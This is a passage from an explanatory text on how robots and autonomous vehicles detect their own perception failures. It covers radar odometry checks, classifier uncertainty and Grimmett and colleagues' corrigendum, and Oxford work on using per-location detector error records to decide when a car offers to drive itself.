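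Aldera, De Martini and colleagues (2019), in *What Could Go Wrong?*, found a warning sign in the matching process. The group's matching method, which goes back to Cen and Newman's *Precise Ego-Motion Estimation with Millimeter-Wave Radar under Diverse and Challenging Conditions* (2018), pairs landmarks in one scan with similar landmarks in the next, then checks the pairs against each other. Fixed objects stay the same distance apart while the vehicle moves, so if two pairs are both correct, the distance between their landmarks should be the same in both scans. The software makes a table of how well each pair agrees with every other pair and calculates the table's principal eigenvector, a list with one number for each pair. The number is high if the pair agrees with many others that also agree among themselves.

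If five of six pairs agree perfectly with one another and the sixth agrees with none, the eigenvector contains five values of 0.45 and one of 0. If only two of the six agree, it contains two values of 0.71 and four of 0. When the values are sorted from largest to smallest, the first list stays level for five values, while the second drops to 0 after two. Aldera and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the sorted list whether the motion estimate was likely to be good.

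Instead of labelling scans by hand, they used weak supervision, in which the training labels come from an imperfect automatic source. Here, that source combined the radar's estimates with measurements from inertial sensors. Gadd explains in *Understanding and controlling deviations from required behaviour* that this labelling happens offline and that the detector uses only radar data on the road. A vehicle without inertial sensors could therefore still run it.

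When the classifier judges a match to be poor, the vehicle relies on a Kalman filter instead. The filter predicts the vehicle's motion from recent estimates and corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to more reliable measurements. While matches are poor, it gives the radar little weight and assumes that the vehicle is moving much as it was before.

The team tested the system on a 15.81-kilometre drive through countryside and town. It reduced the number of failures in motion estimation by 24.7 per cent, and the average errors in distance and rotation also fell on the hardest stretches. The researchers had chosen rural routes because failures were hard to find elsewhere, so the result shows how much the method helps in difficult places but not how often it would be needed on an ordinary drive. The filter is also only a stopgap. At 30 miles an hour, a speed estimate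 that is 5 per cent out puts the estimated position nearly 7 metres from the true one after ten seconds, and a drive along a hedged lane may last much longer.

This method is best suited to unfamiliar conditions because it does not depend on the place or the weather. A snowdrift or ditch should trigger the detector on first encounter if it scatters the matches as the training failures did. The detector may miss a failure that leaves the matches in agreement. For example, if a fence has identical posts every two metres and the software pairs each post with the next one along, all the distances still agree and the eigenvector looks normal, but the estimated motion is wrong by two metres. The warning also comes at the same time as the bad match, so a planner can't use it to avoid the lane.

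Later work added other checks. In *What Goes Around* (2022), Aldera, Gadd and colleagues used the fact that a car cannot slide sideways. Over a quarter of a second its path is close to an arc of a circle, so software can calculate the motion from a single pair of landmarks and discard pairs that imply an impossible motion. Without this rule, radar estimates on a straight road could be off by up to 10 centimetres sideways. In *CorAl* (2022), Adolfsson, Castellano-Quero and colleagues measured how well two radar or laser scans line up after matching and trained a classifier to detect bad alignments. *TBV Radar SLAM* (2023) applied such a check to loop closing, so the software verifies a match before it accepts that the vehicle has returned to an earlier place.

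Radar odometry can still fail where the surroundings look much the same along the route, as on a lane between hedges. In one set of recordings, *RadGeoLoc* (2026), which locates a vehicle by matching radar scans to satellite images, had its worst result on a bridge where the radar detected little except the straight lines of the barriers. The odometry failed and the position error reached 979 metres. *Pushing Radar Odometry Beyond the Pavement* (2026) found that odometry using radar alone still fails on steep and bumpy ground. Adding inertial sensors recovered the vehicle's path in some of these cases, because they keep measuring its movement when the radar has nothing distinctive to detect.

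## Classifiers that are uncertain when they are wrong

Unlike a localiser, a classifier cannot check its answer against hundreds of landmarks, so the main warning of a wrong label is a low confidence score. That helps only if the score tends to be low when the label is wrong. Grimmett and colleagues compared how well the classifiers that roboticists commonly used met this condition, in a 2013 conference paper and a longer journal article published in June 2016. They later withdrew one of the article's main conclusions.

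### What introspection means

In 2013 they defined introspection as a system's ability to moderate an overconfident answer by assessing how well qualified it is to judge a particular input. Like the shorter definition mentioned earlier, this one concerns the classifier's confidence rather than the label it assigns. An introspective classifier may make as many mistakes as any other, but it is uncertain when it makes them and confident mostly when it is right.

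How "qualified" a classifier is depends on its training data. Machine learning usually assumes that the inputs a classifier meets come from the same source, in the same proportions, as its training examples. A robot that works outdoors for months constantly breaks this assumption. It may see a parked car from an angle absent from the training images, or an object that belongs to none of its classes. Grimmett and colleagues argued that more training data would make the resulting errors rarer but could never eliminate them.

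### One trained model or many plausible ones

Suppose that two numbers describe each image of a road sign, so that every training image is a point on a sheet of paper. The stop signs cluster on the left and the "lorries prohibited" signs on the right, and training has to draw a line between them. Many lines would do, some upright and some leaning to either side. A support vector machine (SVM) chooses the one that leaves the widest gap between the line and the nearest points. The usual way to get a probability from it is Platt scaling:

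p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(A × f + B))

Here f is the new point's distance from the line, positive on one side and negative on the other. Software fits A and B to examples kept back from training. The further a point lies from the line, the closer p comes to 0 or 1. A point at the top of the sheet, far from every training example, may therefore get a probability of 0.98 for "lorries prohibited".

The alternative is to keep every plausible line and average their answers, giving more weight to the lines that fit the training data better:

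p(class) = sum over models of p(class according to the model) × p(model given the training data)

Close to the right-hand cluster, three equally plausible lines might give probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96 for "lorries prohibited", which average 0.97. At the top of the sheet the lines have spread apart, and a point there can fall to the right of two of them and to the left of the third. The probabilities might then be 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. Each line is still very confident, but their disagreement lowers the average. Grimmett and colleagues believed that this averaging is a key ingredient of introspection, because plausible models agree near the training data and diverge away from it.

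A Gaussian process classifier averages over infinitely many models. It works like the Gaussian process that predicted the localisation envelope, with an extra step that turns the predicted score and its variance into a probability. In one common version:

p = Φ(predicted score ÷ √(1 + variance))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the score is zero. A score of 2 gives a probability of 0.97 if the variance is 0.1, but only 0.69 if the variance is 15. Paul, Triebel and colleagues had already chosen this kind of classifier to label three-dimensional scans in *Semantic Categorization of Outdoor Scenes with Uncertainty Estimates* because its uncertainty estimates were informative.

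The classifier's uncertainty far from the data depends on the kernel, the formula that measures how similar two inputs are. With the non-linear kernel that the Oxford group used, the score returns to zero, as it did in the envelope model, and the probability returns to 0.5. With a linear kernel, the score and its standard deviation both keep growing in proportion to distance. The probability then levels off, possibly close to 1, so averaging alone does not guarantee that the classifier will be uncertain about a very unusual input.

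The 2016 article compared seven classifiers. Four were SVMs and Gaussian process classifiers, each type with a linear and a non-linear kernel. The fifth, the informative vector machine, is a Gaussian process classifier that saves computation by keeping only some of the training examples, here the 40 per cent that most reduce its uncertainty. LogitBoost adds up 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it, to form a single model. A random forest also has 500 trees, but trains each on a different random part of the data and reports the share of trees that vote for a class. Grimmett and colleagues placed it between the two approaches because it averages over a sample of models.

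### Measuring uncertainty

To compare these classifiers, Grimmett and colleagues needed one measure of uncertainty that applied to all of them. They chose normalised entropy. For a classifier with k classes and probabilities p₁ to pₖ:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ), with logarithms to base k

Normalised entropy, H, is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when every class is equally likely. With two classes and a probability of 0.9 for one of them, H is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.47. At 0.99 it is 0.08 and at 0.999 it is 0.01. The researchers preferred entropy to a simpler measure, the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable classes, because entropy takes every class into account. With only two classes, the measures behave much alike.

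Unlike entropy, which describes a single answer, calibration is a property of many answers together. A classifier is calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it gives a confidence of 0.9, and likewise at every other level. A classifier can be calibrated without being introspective. In the earlier example of 1,000 image patches, 100 of which contain a traffic light, a classifier that labelled every patch "background" with a confidence of 0.9 would be right 900 times and perfectly calibrated. But its 100 mistakes would have the same entropy as its 900 correct answers, 0.47, so a car could not use entropy to tell them apart.

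Calibration also holds only for the kind of data it was measured on. A detector may be well calibrated by day yet assign 0.99 confidence to wrong labels at night. Introspection, by contrast, is supposed to extend to any input.

Grimmett and colleagues did not always distinguish the two ideas. They proposed a strict standard under which one in ten classifications "with an uncertainty of 0.9" should be wrong. They must have meant a confidence of 0.9, since an entropy of 0.9 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.68. With that correction, the standard is calibration. In *Confidence Boosting*, Triebel, Grimmett and Posner proposed a more distinctive measure, based on the correlation between how certain a classifier is and whether it is right. The classifier that always answers "background" would get no credit on this measure, because its certainty never varies.

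### Road signs that no classifier had seen

The most direct test used photographs of German road signs. Grimmett and colleagues trained each classifier on 200 stop signs and 200 "lorries prohibited" signs, then tested it on another 200 of each. All seven classifiers scored 1.000 for both precision and recall, so the usual measures did not distinguish them.

The researchers then showed the classifiers five signs that were in neither class: roadworks ahead, keep left, a 70 km/h limit, yield, and right ahead. The classifiers could answer only "stop" or "lorries prohibited", so the best available response was a probability near 0.5 and an entropy near 1. The team repeated the test 40 times for each sign with new random samples. For each classifier, the table gives the lowest, highest, and mean of the five signs' average entropies.

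| Classifier | Averages over models | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian process | Yes | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | Yes | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Informative vector machine | Yes | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | Over a sample | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Non-linear SVM | No | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Linear SVM | No | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

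An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to a confidence of about 99.8 per cent, so LogitBoost was almost certain that a sign it had never seen was one of the two it had been trained on. The Gaussian process classifiers did much better, but an entropy of 0.72 still corresponds to a confidence of 80 per cent, and their lowest entropies to about 88 per cent. A car that requested help only when confidence fell below 80 per cent would have missed many of these signs even with the best classifiers in the test.

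The gap between the SVMs and the Gaussian processes is less certain than the gap between LogitBoost and the other classifiers. The published standard errors are large, and for three of the five signs the difference between the linear SVM and the linear Gaussian process is smaller than their combined standard error.

In the 2013 version of the test, the non-linear SVM gave an entropy between 0.31 and 0.34, or a confidence of about 94 per cent, for four of the five unseen signs, with little variation from image to image. A non-linear SVM's score approaches a constant for inputs far from all its training examples, and Platt scaling converts that constant into a fixed probability, which need not be 0.5.

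More training data may make classifiers more confident when they are wrong. The 2013 classifiers learned from 400 examples of each sign instead of 200, and most were more confident about the unseen signs. The non-linear Gaussian process had a mean entropy of 0.56 in that test and 0.26 on one sign, the same as the non-linear SVM. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough. But Grimmett and colleagues also observed that the informative vector machine became more confident in both its right and wrong answers as it kept more of its training examples.

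The 70 km/h sign produced the least uncertainty, which the researchers attributed to its similarity to the "lorries prohibited" sign, also a white disc with a red rim. This result points to a general weakness of the approach. The software described each sign by 200 numbers, each recording how well part of the image matched a stored patch. A classifier can be uncertain about a new object only if the object's numbers, as the kernel compares them, are far from those of the training examples. Grimmett and colleagues conceded that nothing guarantees this. A new object may look quite different to a person while its numbers fall in the middle of a cluster of training examples.

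### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

A detector on the road faces a slightly different problem. It separates one class, such as pedestrians, from a "background" class that is supposed to cover everything else. In principle, every object belongs to one of these two classes, but a few hundred background patches cannot represent everything a street may contain.

Grimmett and colleagues tested the seven classifiers on traffic lights filmed in Paris, pedestrians from the carmaker Daimler's collection, and cars from the KITTI recordings. They trained on only 700 or 750 patches each time, partly so that rare failures would show up in a test of practical size. The table gives the F1 scores, with a probability above 0.5 counted as a detection.

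| Classifier | Traffic lights | Pedestrians | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative vector machine | 0.954 | 0.911 | 0.790 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.950 | 0.913 | 0.790 |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Non-linear SVM | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.790 |
| Linear SVM | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.757 |
| LogitBoost | 0.942 | 0.869 | 0.747 |
| Random forest | 0.946 | 0.744 | 0.682 |

Apart from the random forest, and to some extent LogitBoost, the classifiers perform similarly. Of the 2,000 cars in the test, the non-linear SVM missed about 500 and the non-linear Gaussian process about 530. It is more useful to compare how confident each classifier was about the cars it missed.

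The researchers accepted only labels whose entropy was below a limit, and counted correct and incorrect labels as they raised the limit. The SVMs and LogitBoost made many of their mistakes at low entropy, while the Gaussian process classifiers made most of theirs only at high entropy. In one Paris image, all five classifiers tested in 2013 mistook a traffic light for background, but only the two Gaussian processes did so with high uncertainty.

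But the Gaussian processes were also less confident about many correct labels, so a car using them would more often have to do something other than accept the label. In a survey of such methods, Ruggieri and Pugnana list the options as giving no answer, passing the input to another model or a human expert, or reporting the uncertainty to the user. The random forest was an extreme case. Its probabilities were seldom far from 0.5, so it was uncertain about nearly all its labels, including the correct ones.

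Uncertainty can also help choose new training examples. In active learning, a robot asks a person to label the images about which its classifier is least certain, so it never asks about images it has confidently misclassified. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues found that an introspective learner asked more informative questions than an SVM and learned faster.

### From a probability to a decision

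To find out whether introspection made a vehicle safer, Grimmett and colleagues turned each probability into a choice between stopping and going. Let p be the probability that an object is in the way. Stopping for nothing costs 1, driving on when something is there costs c, and a correct decision costs nothing. The expected costs are:

cost of going = c × p

cost of stopping = 1 × (1 − p)

The vehicle takes the cheaper option, so it stops when c × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when

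p > 1 ÷ (1 + c)

If missing an object is as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the threshold is 0.5. If it is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.25, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.001. The table shows what happens to two pedestrians whom a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss.

| Cost ratio c | Vehicle stops if p exceeds | Pedestrian given p = 0.3 | Pedestrian given p = 0.0005 |
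|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Goes | Goes |
| 3 | 0.25 | Stops | Goes |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | Stops | Goes |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0000001 | Stops | Stops |

A moderate cost ratio is enough to protect the first pedestrian because the classifier was unsure. Protecting the second requires a ratio of about 2,000, at which the vehicle would also stop for almost any shadow. When emergency braking assists a human driver, braking unnecessarily is the worse error. If it is ten times worse than failing to brake, the cost ratio c is 0.1 and the system should brake only when p exceeds 0.91.

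Grimmett and colleagues recommended setting costs that reflect how bad each outcome is and using the formula to determine the behaviour, because people can usually judge how bad an outcome is more easily than they can pick a probability threshold. But this method depends on very small probabilities being accurate. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the vehicle has to distinguish a 1-in-500 chance of a pedestrian from a 1-in-2,000 chance. Checking such a figure would take thousands of patches that had all received about that probability, and the whole car test contained 7,000.

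The experiment varied c from 1 to 10 million and added up the cost of every decision. In the original results, the SVMs' costs rose steeply as c increased. The article opened with a chart of "catastrophic decisions", in which the two SVMs and LogitBoost had 10 to 44 each and the other four classifiers had none. The article concluded that classifiers that average over models would make better decisions and cause "fewer catastrophic accidents", even where their F1 scores were lower.

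### The corrigendum

Grimmett and colleagues then found a fault in their comparison and published a corrigendum. The limits they had set on the step of the SVM software that fits the probabilities prevented the SVMs from returning any value between about one in a million and 0.0025. Some patches that should have received a probability in that range got one below one in a million instead.

The fault makes no difference while the stopping threshold is above 0.0025. The threshold falls below 0.0025 once the cost ratio c passes about 400, and the experiment tested ratios up to 10 million. Suppose a pedestrian should have received a probability of 0.002. At a ratio of 1,000 the threshold is 0.001, so the vehicle should stop. With the fault, the SVM might report a probability below 0.000001, and the vehicle would drive on unless c was a million or more. At each ratio where it drove on, the missed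 pedestrian would add the full value of c to the SVM's total.

After correcting the limits, the researchers reran the test ten times for each classifier. Both SVMs improved, especially the non-linear one. On traffic lights, the linear SVM still had a higher cost than every classifier except LogitBoost. On pedestrians, both SVMs still made bad decisions, though less catastrophic ones. On cars, the linear SVM did as badly as before. The extra runs also showed the linear Gaussian process making catastrophic decisions on cars, where the original chart had shown none.

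The researchers withdrew the article's main practical claim. They now concluded that the differences in introspection were too small to affect high-confidence decisions consistently, and that none of the seven classifiers was introspective enough to avoid catastrophic decisions on all three data sets. The random forest avoided serious errors only by being uncertain about everything. According to the corrigendum, the fault affected the "catastrophic decisions" chart, so the chart's counts are not evidence that one kind of classifier is safer than another.

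The scoring partly explains why the result was so fragile. A vehicle that stopped at all 5,000 clear patches in the car test would receive a total penalty of 5,000. At a ratio of 10 million, the penalty for one car that the classifier had ruled out with near certainty is 2,000 times as large. A single such patch can therefore decide the comparison, and a few runs may not include one.

The corrigendum does support the argument that introspection matters, using two imaginary classifiers that are both wrong a quarter of the time. One is equally likely to be wrong whatever probability it gives, while the other makes all its mistakes when it gives a probability near 0.5. In simulations with 2,000 objects and 5,000 clear patches, the second never incurred a higher penalty than the first at any ratio, and often incurred a lower one. This shows that the distribution of errors matters even when their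 number is the same. The simulations don't show how to build the better classifier, and none of the real classifiers did as well.

The road-sign results also hold. The fault could lower the entropy of any SVM answer by at most 0.025, while the average gap between the SVMs and the Gaussian processes was more than 0.2. The F1 scores are unaffected because they use a threshold of 0.5. On all three detection datasets, the averaging classifiers were still more uncertain than the others when they made mistakes. Grimmett and colleagues now described the Gaussian processes as only "slightly more introspective" than the SVMs. They added that they had not controlled for the choice of kernel or for how each classifier's scores became probabilities.

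### Correcting the scores instead

A good deal of the original contrast may come from how the classifiers' scores were converted into probabilities. The SVMs used a formula with parameters fitted to held-back data, while LogitBoost used the same formula with fixed parameters, A = −2 and B = 0. LogitBoost's extreme confidence about unseen signs may come partly from those values and not only from its reliance on a single model.

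In *Introspective Classification for Pedestrian Detection*, Blair, Thompson and Robertson (2014) tested this kind of correction on a leading pedestrian detector of the time, which also adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. To measure reliability, they squared the difference between each predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), doubled it, and averaged the results. A perfect detector scores 0 on this measure, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.5.

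| Method | Pedestrians missed | False positives | Squared error | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, fixed conversion | 46 | 326 | 0.797 | 0.058 |
| Boosted trees, Platt scaling | 62 | 93 | 0.331 | 0.058 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 60 | 1,030 | 0.595 | 142 |

With the fixed conversion, the detector's probabilities were worse than answering 0.5 every time. Platt scaling more than halved the error without slowing the detector, although it then missed 16 more pedestrians. The Gaussian process did worse than the rescaled trees, largely because of its many false positives, and took more than two minutes an image. The times are only a rough guide because the programs were in different languages, but the Gaussian process's computation for each new input does grow with the square of the number of training examples. Blair and colleagues also tried using the Gaussian process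 only to recheck windows the faster detector had flagged, and judged that even this was arguably not worth the extra computation.

Their test images showed pedestrians in ordinary surroundings, like those in the training set, so the results suggest that on familiar data, a correction that takes little computation gives better probabilities than averaging over models. The argument for averaging depends on unfamiliar inputs, and the main Oxford evidence on those comes from five road signs. Platt scaling is unreliable on such inputs because it is fitted to familiar examples, and it made the SVMs overconfident about the unseen signs. The corrigendum left deep neural networks to later work, and they have since replaced most of these classifiers.

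Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a separate check. *Introspective Perception*, which concerns small drones that fly by camera, describes training a second model to predict from the raw sensor data when the vision system will fail. This model could flag a mistake that the vision system makes with complete confidence, if the mistake resembles past failures. At Oxford, Gurău and others had noticed that detectors fail more often in some places than in others, which suggested keeping a performance record for each stretch of road.

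## Using past detector errors to decide when to offer autonomy

The Oxford group used records of where a detector had failed to decide when a vehicle should offer to drive itself. Under "autonomy on offer", the vehicle makes this offer only where it is confident, and otherwise leaves control to a person.

### The offer on the dashboard

The group demonstrated the idea in public with the RobotCar at Begbroke in February 2013. Newman explained in the BBC's *Self-driving car given UK test run at Oxford University* that a person first drove a route while the car built a 3D model of its surroundings. When the car next travelled that route, the prompt appeared on the iPad. In Oxford University's *Robot electric car shows off iPad 'auto drive'*, Newman imagined it as the question "I know this route, do you want me to drive?" He wanted every car to drive itself some of the time, on trips such as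 the commute or the school run, rather than a few cars to drive themselves all the time.

Edwards (2013) reported in *UK's RobotCar demonstrated (w/ Video)* that the car did not offer autonomy if its three onboard computers were in conflict. If a problem arose while the car was driving itself, the iPad prompted the driver to resume control, and the car slowed to a stop if the driver did not respond.

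In all these accounts the offer depends on the car knowing the route, which is a matter of localisation, and none mentions checking how well the car would detect people along it. The Oxford Robotics Institute wrote in its *RobotCar Overview* that the car offers to drive "when it is safe to do so", but did not explain how the car determines this. Dirk Gorissen, an engineer at the group's company, Oxbotica, likewise said in Robohub's *Oxbotica's autonomous vehicle software learns its environment and how it changes* (2016) that the company's system would "offer autonomy as and when it is confident enough". By then Gurău, Posner and others had begun to work out what a car's confidence in detecting pedestrians should be based on.

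### Pedestrians look alike, but backgrounds differ

Their starting point was a finding about place in *Wrong Today, Right Tomorrow* (Hawke, Gurău and colleagues, 2015). The researchers used a pedestrian detector that slides a window across the image and classifies each patch. They trained it on 1,237 pictures of pedestrians and about 12,000 background patches from a public collection. They then used hard negative mining, a standard technique in which engineers run the detector on images without pedestrians and add the patches it wrongly reports to the training data as further examples of background.

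Engineers normally stop mining a detector's errors for training examples when training ends, but Hawke and colleagues continued throughout the vehicle's working life. Images from an ordinary drive are unlabelled, so their software checked each detection against a 3D map of the street. If a supposed pedestrian was not standing on the ground, or would have to be far too tall or short for a person, the software rejected the detection and stored the patch as background. It retrained the detector after every drive. Gurău, Hawke and colleagues had already tried this on 17 kilometres of driving for *Learning on the Job*.

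The new test used 12 drives by the Wildcat, about 40 kilometres in all. Four took place in north Oxford in January, four in north Oxford in May and four in central Oxford in August. The team trained a separate detector on each group, then tested all three on another two kilometres, recorded in north Oxford in January and labelled by hand.

The detector trained on the January drives did best. The May drives on the same route also helped, though less. The drives in central Oxford produced no improvement, though they supplied three times as many images as the January drives. When the team trained a single detector on all 12 drives in date order, the detector improved with the January data and then got worse with the May and August data.

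Hawke and colleagues explained that pedestrians look much the same everywhere, but the background varies with the street and the season. A detector that learns to ignore the hedges on one road does no better on another, and may lose some of what it had learned before. This explanation is plausible for the simple linear classifier they used. A large neural network might be able to learn the backgrounds of a whole city, but the experiment does not test that.

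The evidence comes from one test route in one season. The central Oxford drives differed from the test in both place and time of year, so the comparison cannot fully separate their effects. The 3D check finds only false positives, because a pedestrian the detector misses produces no detection to check. If the software wrongly rejects a real pedestrian, it trains the detector to ignore people who look similar.

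### Counting successes and failures at each place

Retraining a detector makes mistakes rarer but does not show when the next one is likely. Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016), in *Fit for Purpose?*, left the detector unchanged and counted its mistakes at each place. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, described the method in more detail and tested it on a second detector. The method treats the detector as a black box, so it should work with any detector whose outputs can be checked independently.

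The software divides a route into locations. At each one it records a 1 for every true positive and a 0 for every false positive or false negative. It uses these to estimate θ, the probability that an observation at that location is a success. For a given θ, the probability of a particular run of n independent observations with k successes is:

θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

The software does not reduce θ to a single figure. It keeps a beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of every value between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape:

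plausibility of θ ∝ θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

At a location the vehicle has never visited, α and β are both 1, which makes the curve flat (a uniform prior). Multiplying the two formulas adds their exponents, so the updated curve is also a beta distribution, with α = 1 + k and β = 1 + n − k. The performance record consists of one such pair for each location, and updating it takes only addition.

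Suppose the detector has succeeded in 8 of 10 observations near a bus stop. The record there is Beta(9, 3), which has an average of 9/12, or 0.75. After 80 successes in 100 observations, the average would be similar, at 0.79, but the curve would be far narrower because there are ten times as many observations.

### From a record to an offer

To turn the curve into a decision, the designer chooses a threshold, τ. The detector counts as failing at a location if θ is at or below τ, and as performing well if θ is above it. The designer also decides how bad each mistake would be:

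| Action | Detector is failing | Detector is performing well |
|---|---|---|
| Offer autonomy | Loss of L_offer | No loss |
| Deny autonomy | No loss | Loss of L_deny |

The vehicle multiplies each loss by the chance of incurring it and takes the action with the lower expected loss, as in the choice between stopping and going that Grimmett and colleagues studied. The probability P that an offer is wrong is the probability that θ is at or below τ. With τ at 0.5, P at the bus stop is 0.033, the same as the chance of getting at least 9 heads in 11 tosses of a fair coin (67 in 2,048). If a wrong denial has a loss of 1 and a wrong offer a loss of 10, offering has an expected loss of 0.33 and denying 0.97, so the vehicle offers to drive. If a wrong offer has a loss of 100, the expected loss of offering rises to 3.3 and the vehicle leaves control with the driver. The decision changes when the loss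 from a wrong offer is about 30 times the loss from a wrong denial.

The threshold matters as much as the costs. For the same bus stop:

| Threshold τ | Probability that θ is at or below τ | Vehicle offers if a wrong offer costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.033 | 30 wrong denials |
| 0.6 | 0.119 | 7.4 wrong denials |
| 0.75 | 0.455 | 1.2 wrong denials |
| 0.9 | 0.910 | 0.1 wrong denials |

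Gurău and colleagues gave their main results for thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.5, a detector that is wrong in nearly half its observations still counts as performing well, which is a low standard for driving past a bus stop. A stricter threshold needs much more evidence. Starting from a flat prior, the detector would need 458 successes and no failures at one location before there was a 99 per cent probability that θ was above 0.99.

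### Choosing which past visits count

Past visits to a street include some made in sunshine, in rain and after dark, so not all of them are a good guide to how the detector will perform in current conditions. Gurău and colleagues therefore compared two ways of choosing which past observations to use. Their location model uses every observation made within a fixed distance of the vehicle, as measured by GPS. Their appearance model uses only past images that look like the live one.

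To find those images, the appearance model uses the experience-based navigation described earlier to localise the live image against the stored experiences. It then takes the detector's results from the images that match best. Gurău and colleagues reasoned that if two images share enough features for localisation, the detector will probably do about equally well on both. The model leaves out dissimilar visits altogether rather than giving them a smaller weight. At night it would draw mainly on night drives, even if a daytime image came from a slightly closer spot.

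The location model needs no live image, so the software can use it to estimate the detector's performance along a whole route before the vehicle sets out. The appearance model can provide an estimate for a location only when the vehicle is there with its camera running. Gurău and colleagues expected that operators would eventually use the route estimates to schedule fleets of autonomous vehicles.

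### Eight drives round Milton Keynes

The team tested both models on 60 kilometres of driving in Milton Keynes. A vehicle drove the same route eight times in six months, in varying conditions, and recorded about 70,000 images. The team tested the models on each drive in turn, using records from the other seven, so in most cases the records included later drives.

They used two pedestrian detectors. One was a support vector machine much like Hawke's, trained on the same public dataset and then on its own mistakes in central Oxford. The other, MS-CNN, was a deep neural network that ranked among the best pedestrian detectors of its time on public benchmarks.

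Labelling 70,000 images by hand was impractical, so the team treated the output of a second, laser-based detector as correct. A camera detection counted as a true positive if its box and a laser detection's box overlapped by at least half the area the two covered together. The vehicle needs the laser only while it builds the records.

The models then made one decision per image. Offering autonomy was wrong if the detector made any mistake in that image, and denying it was wrong if the detector made none. The table gives each kind of error as a percentage of all images, with τ set to 0.6 and equal costs.

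| Rule | Support vector machine: wrong denials | Wrong offers | Total | MS-CNN: wrong denials | Wrong offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer | 0 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 0 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Always deny | 56.6 | 0 | 56.6 | 49.4 | 0 | 49.4 |
| Location model | 51.4 | 1.4 | 52.8 | 39.7 | 6.9 | 46.5 |
| Appearance model | 27.7 | 12.4 | 40.0 | 30.7 | 14.1 | 44.8 |

The first two rows are calculated from the published figures. The share of images on which the detector made no mistake is the share on which a model offered autonomy, minus the wrong offers, plus the wrong denials. Both models give 56.6 per cent for the support vector machine and 49.4 per cent for MS-CNN.

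At this threshold, the location model with the support vector machine was wrong 52.8 per cent of the time, whereas a car that always offered autonomy would have been wrong 43.4 per cent of the time. This is an exception to Gurău and colleagues' conclusion that always offering and always denying both led to considerably more mistakes than their models did. The appearance model beat the better of these two fixed rules by 3.4 percentage points with the support vector machine and by 4.6 with MS-CNN. The gains were much larger in the 2016 paper, which set τ at 0.5 and used an earlier version of the support vector machine. There, the better fixed rule was wrong on 48.4 per cent of images, the location model on 41.3 per cent and the appearance model on 33.2 per cent.

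A designer would normally treat a wrong offer as the worse mistake. When the team made it three times as costly as a wrong denial, with τ still at 0.6, wrong offers fell by about half to two-thirds. With MS-CNN, the appearance model made 7.4 per cent instead of 14.1, and offered autonomy on 18 per cent of images instead of 33. (For the location model with the support vector machine, the article gives the share of the route offered as 6.57 per cent at both cost ratios. The second figure looks like a misprint, since the other numbers imply about 2 per cent.)

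But the models do worse when each wrong offer counts as three wrong denials. With MS-CNN, the penalty per 100 images would have been 49.4 units for never offering autonomy, 52.3 for the location model and 60.7 for the appearance model. With the support vector machine, both models would have had about the same penalty as never offering autonomy. A higher threshold would probably have suited this weighting better.

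The records identified safer stretches only to a limited extent. When the appearance model offered autonomy with MS-CNN, 43 per cent of the images contained at least one detection mistake, compared with 51 per cent of all images. With the support vector machine, the figures were 30 and 43 per cent. Many of these mistakes may have been harmless, because the test counted a missed pedestrian far down the road the same as one in the car's path.

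The location model made fewer wrong offers mainly because it seldom offered autonomy. With the support vector machine, it offered autonomy on 6.6 per cent of images, compared with 41.3 per cent for the appearance model. For a fairer comparison, the team adjusted both models to offer autonomy on about the same share of the route. At 50 per cent, wrong offers were 15.9 per cent for the appearance model and 18.4 per cent for the location model. Wrong denials were 17.3 and 19.1 per cent, respectively. The appearance model was also better at 30 and 70 per cent. The 2017 article repeats these figures from the 2016 paper, although the support vector machine had improved in between, so they probably describe the older version.

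Choosing visits by appearance helped less with MS-CNN. Gurău and colleagues suggested that the network was already less sensitive to changes in light and weather, which would leave less for the appearance model to account for.

### Failures that belong to a place

The group's published examples show the importance of place more clearly than the totals do. One bicycle rack caused a false pedestrian detection on every visit, and the support vector machine misclassified a particular pole. Other failures came from the camera's exposure. Images were too dark on entering a tunnel and too bright on leaving it, so these failures also happened at a fixed place. A record of past errors at each place captures all of these without anyone having to work out the cause.

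The decisions to offer or deny autonomy changed too often for a real driver. With MS-CNN as the detector and both the detection and decision thresholds at 0.7, the decision changed every metre on average. At 30 miles an hour, that is 13 changes a second, while a driver may need up to 15 seconds to resume control. The longest run of correct predictions was 55 metres, and the longest run of wrong ones was 30 metres. Gurău and colleagues left this problem for later work. Since the location model can score a route in advance, a planner could offer autonomy only on stretches several hundred metres long where the detector's past record was good throughout, but the results do not show how many such stretches there were.

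### Testing the assumptions

The method counts true positives, false positives and false negatives, but not the times the detector correctly reports nothing. Suppose the car has passed a quiet lawn seven times. On six drives the detector correctly reported nobody, and on the seventh it reported a pedestrian who was not there. The record contains no successes and one failure, giving Beta(1, 2), and the probability that θ is at or below 0.6 is 84 per cent, so the car will deny autonomy there. The test, however, counts an empty image with no detections as perfect performance. This mismatch probably explains many of the location model's wrong denials.

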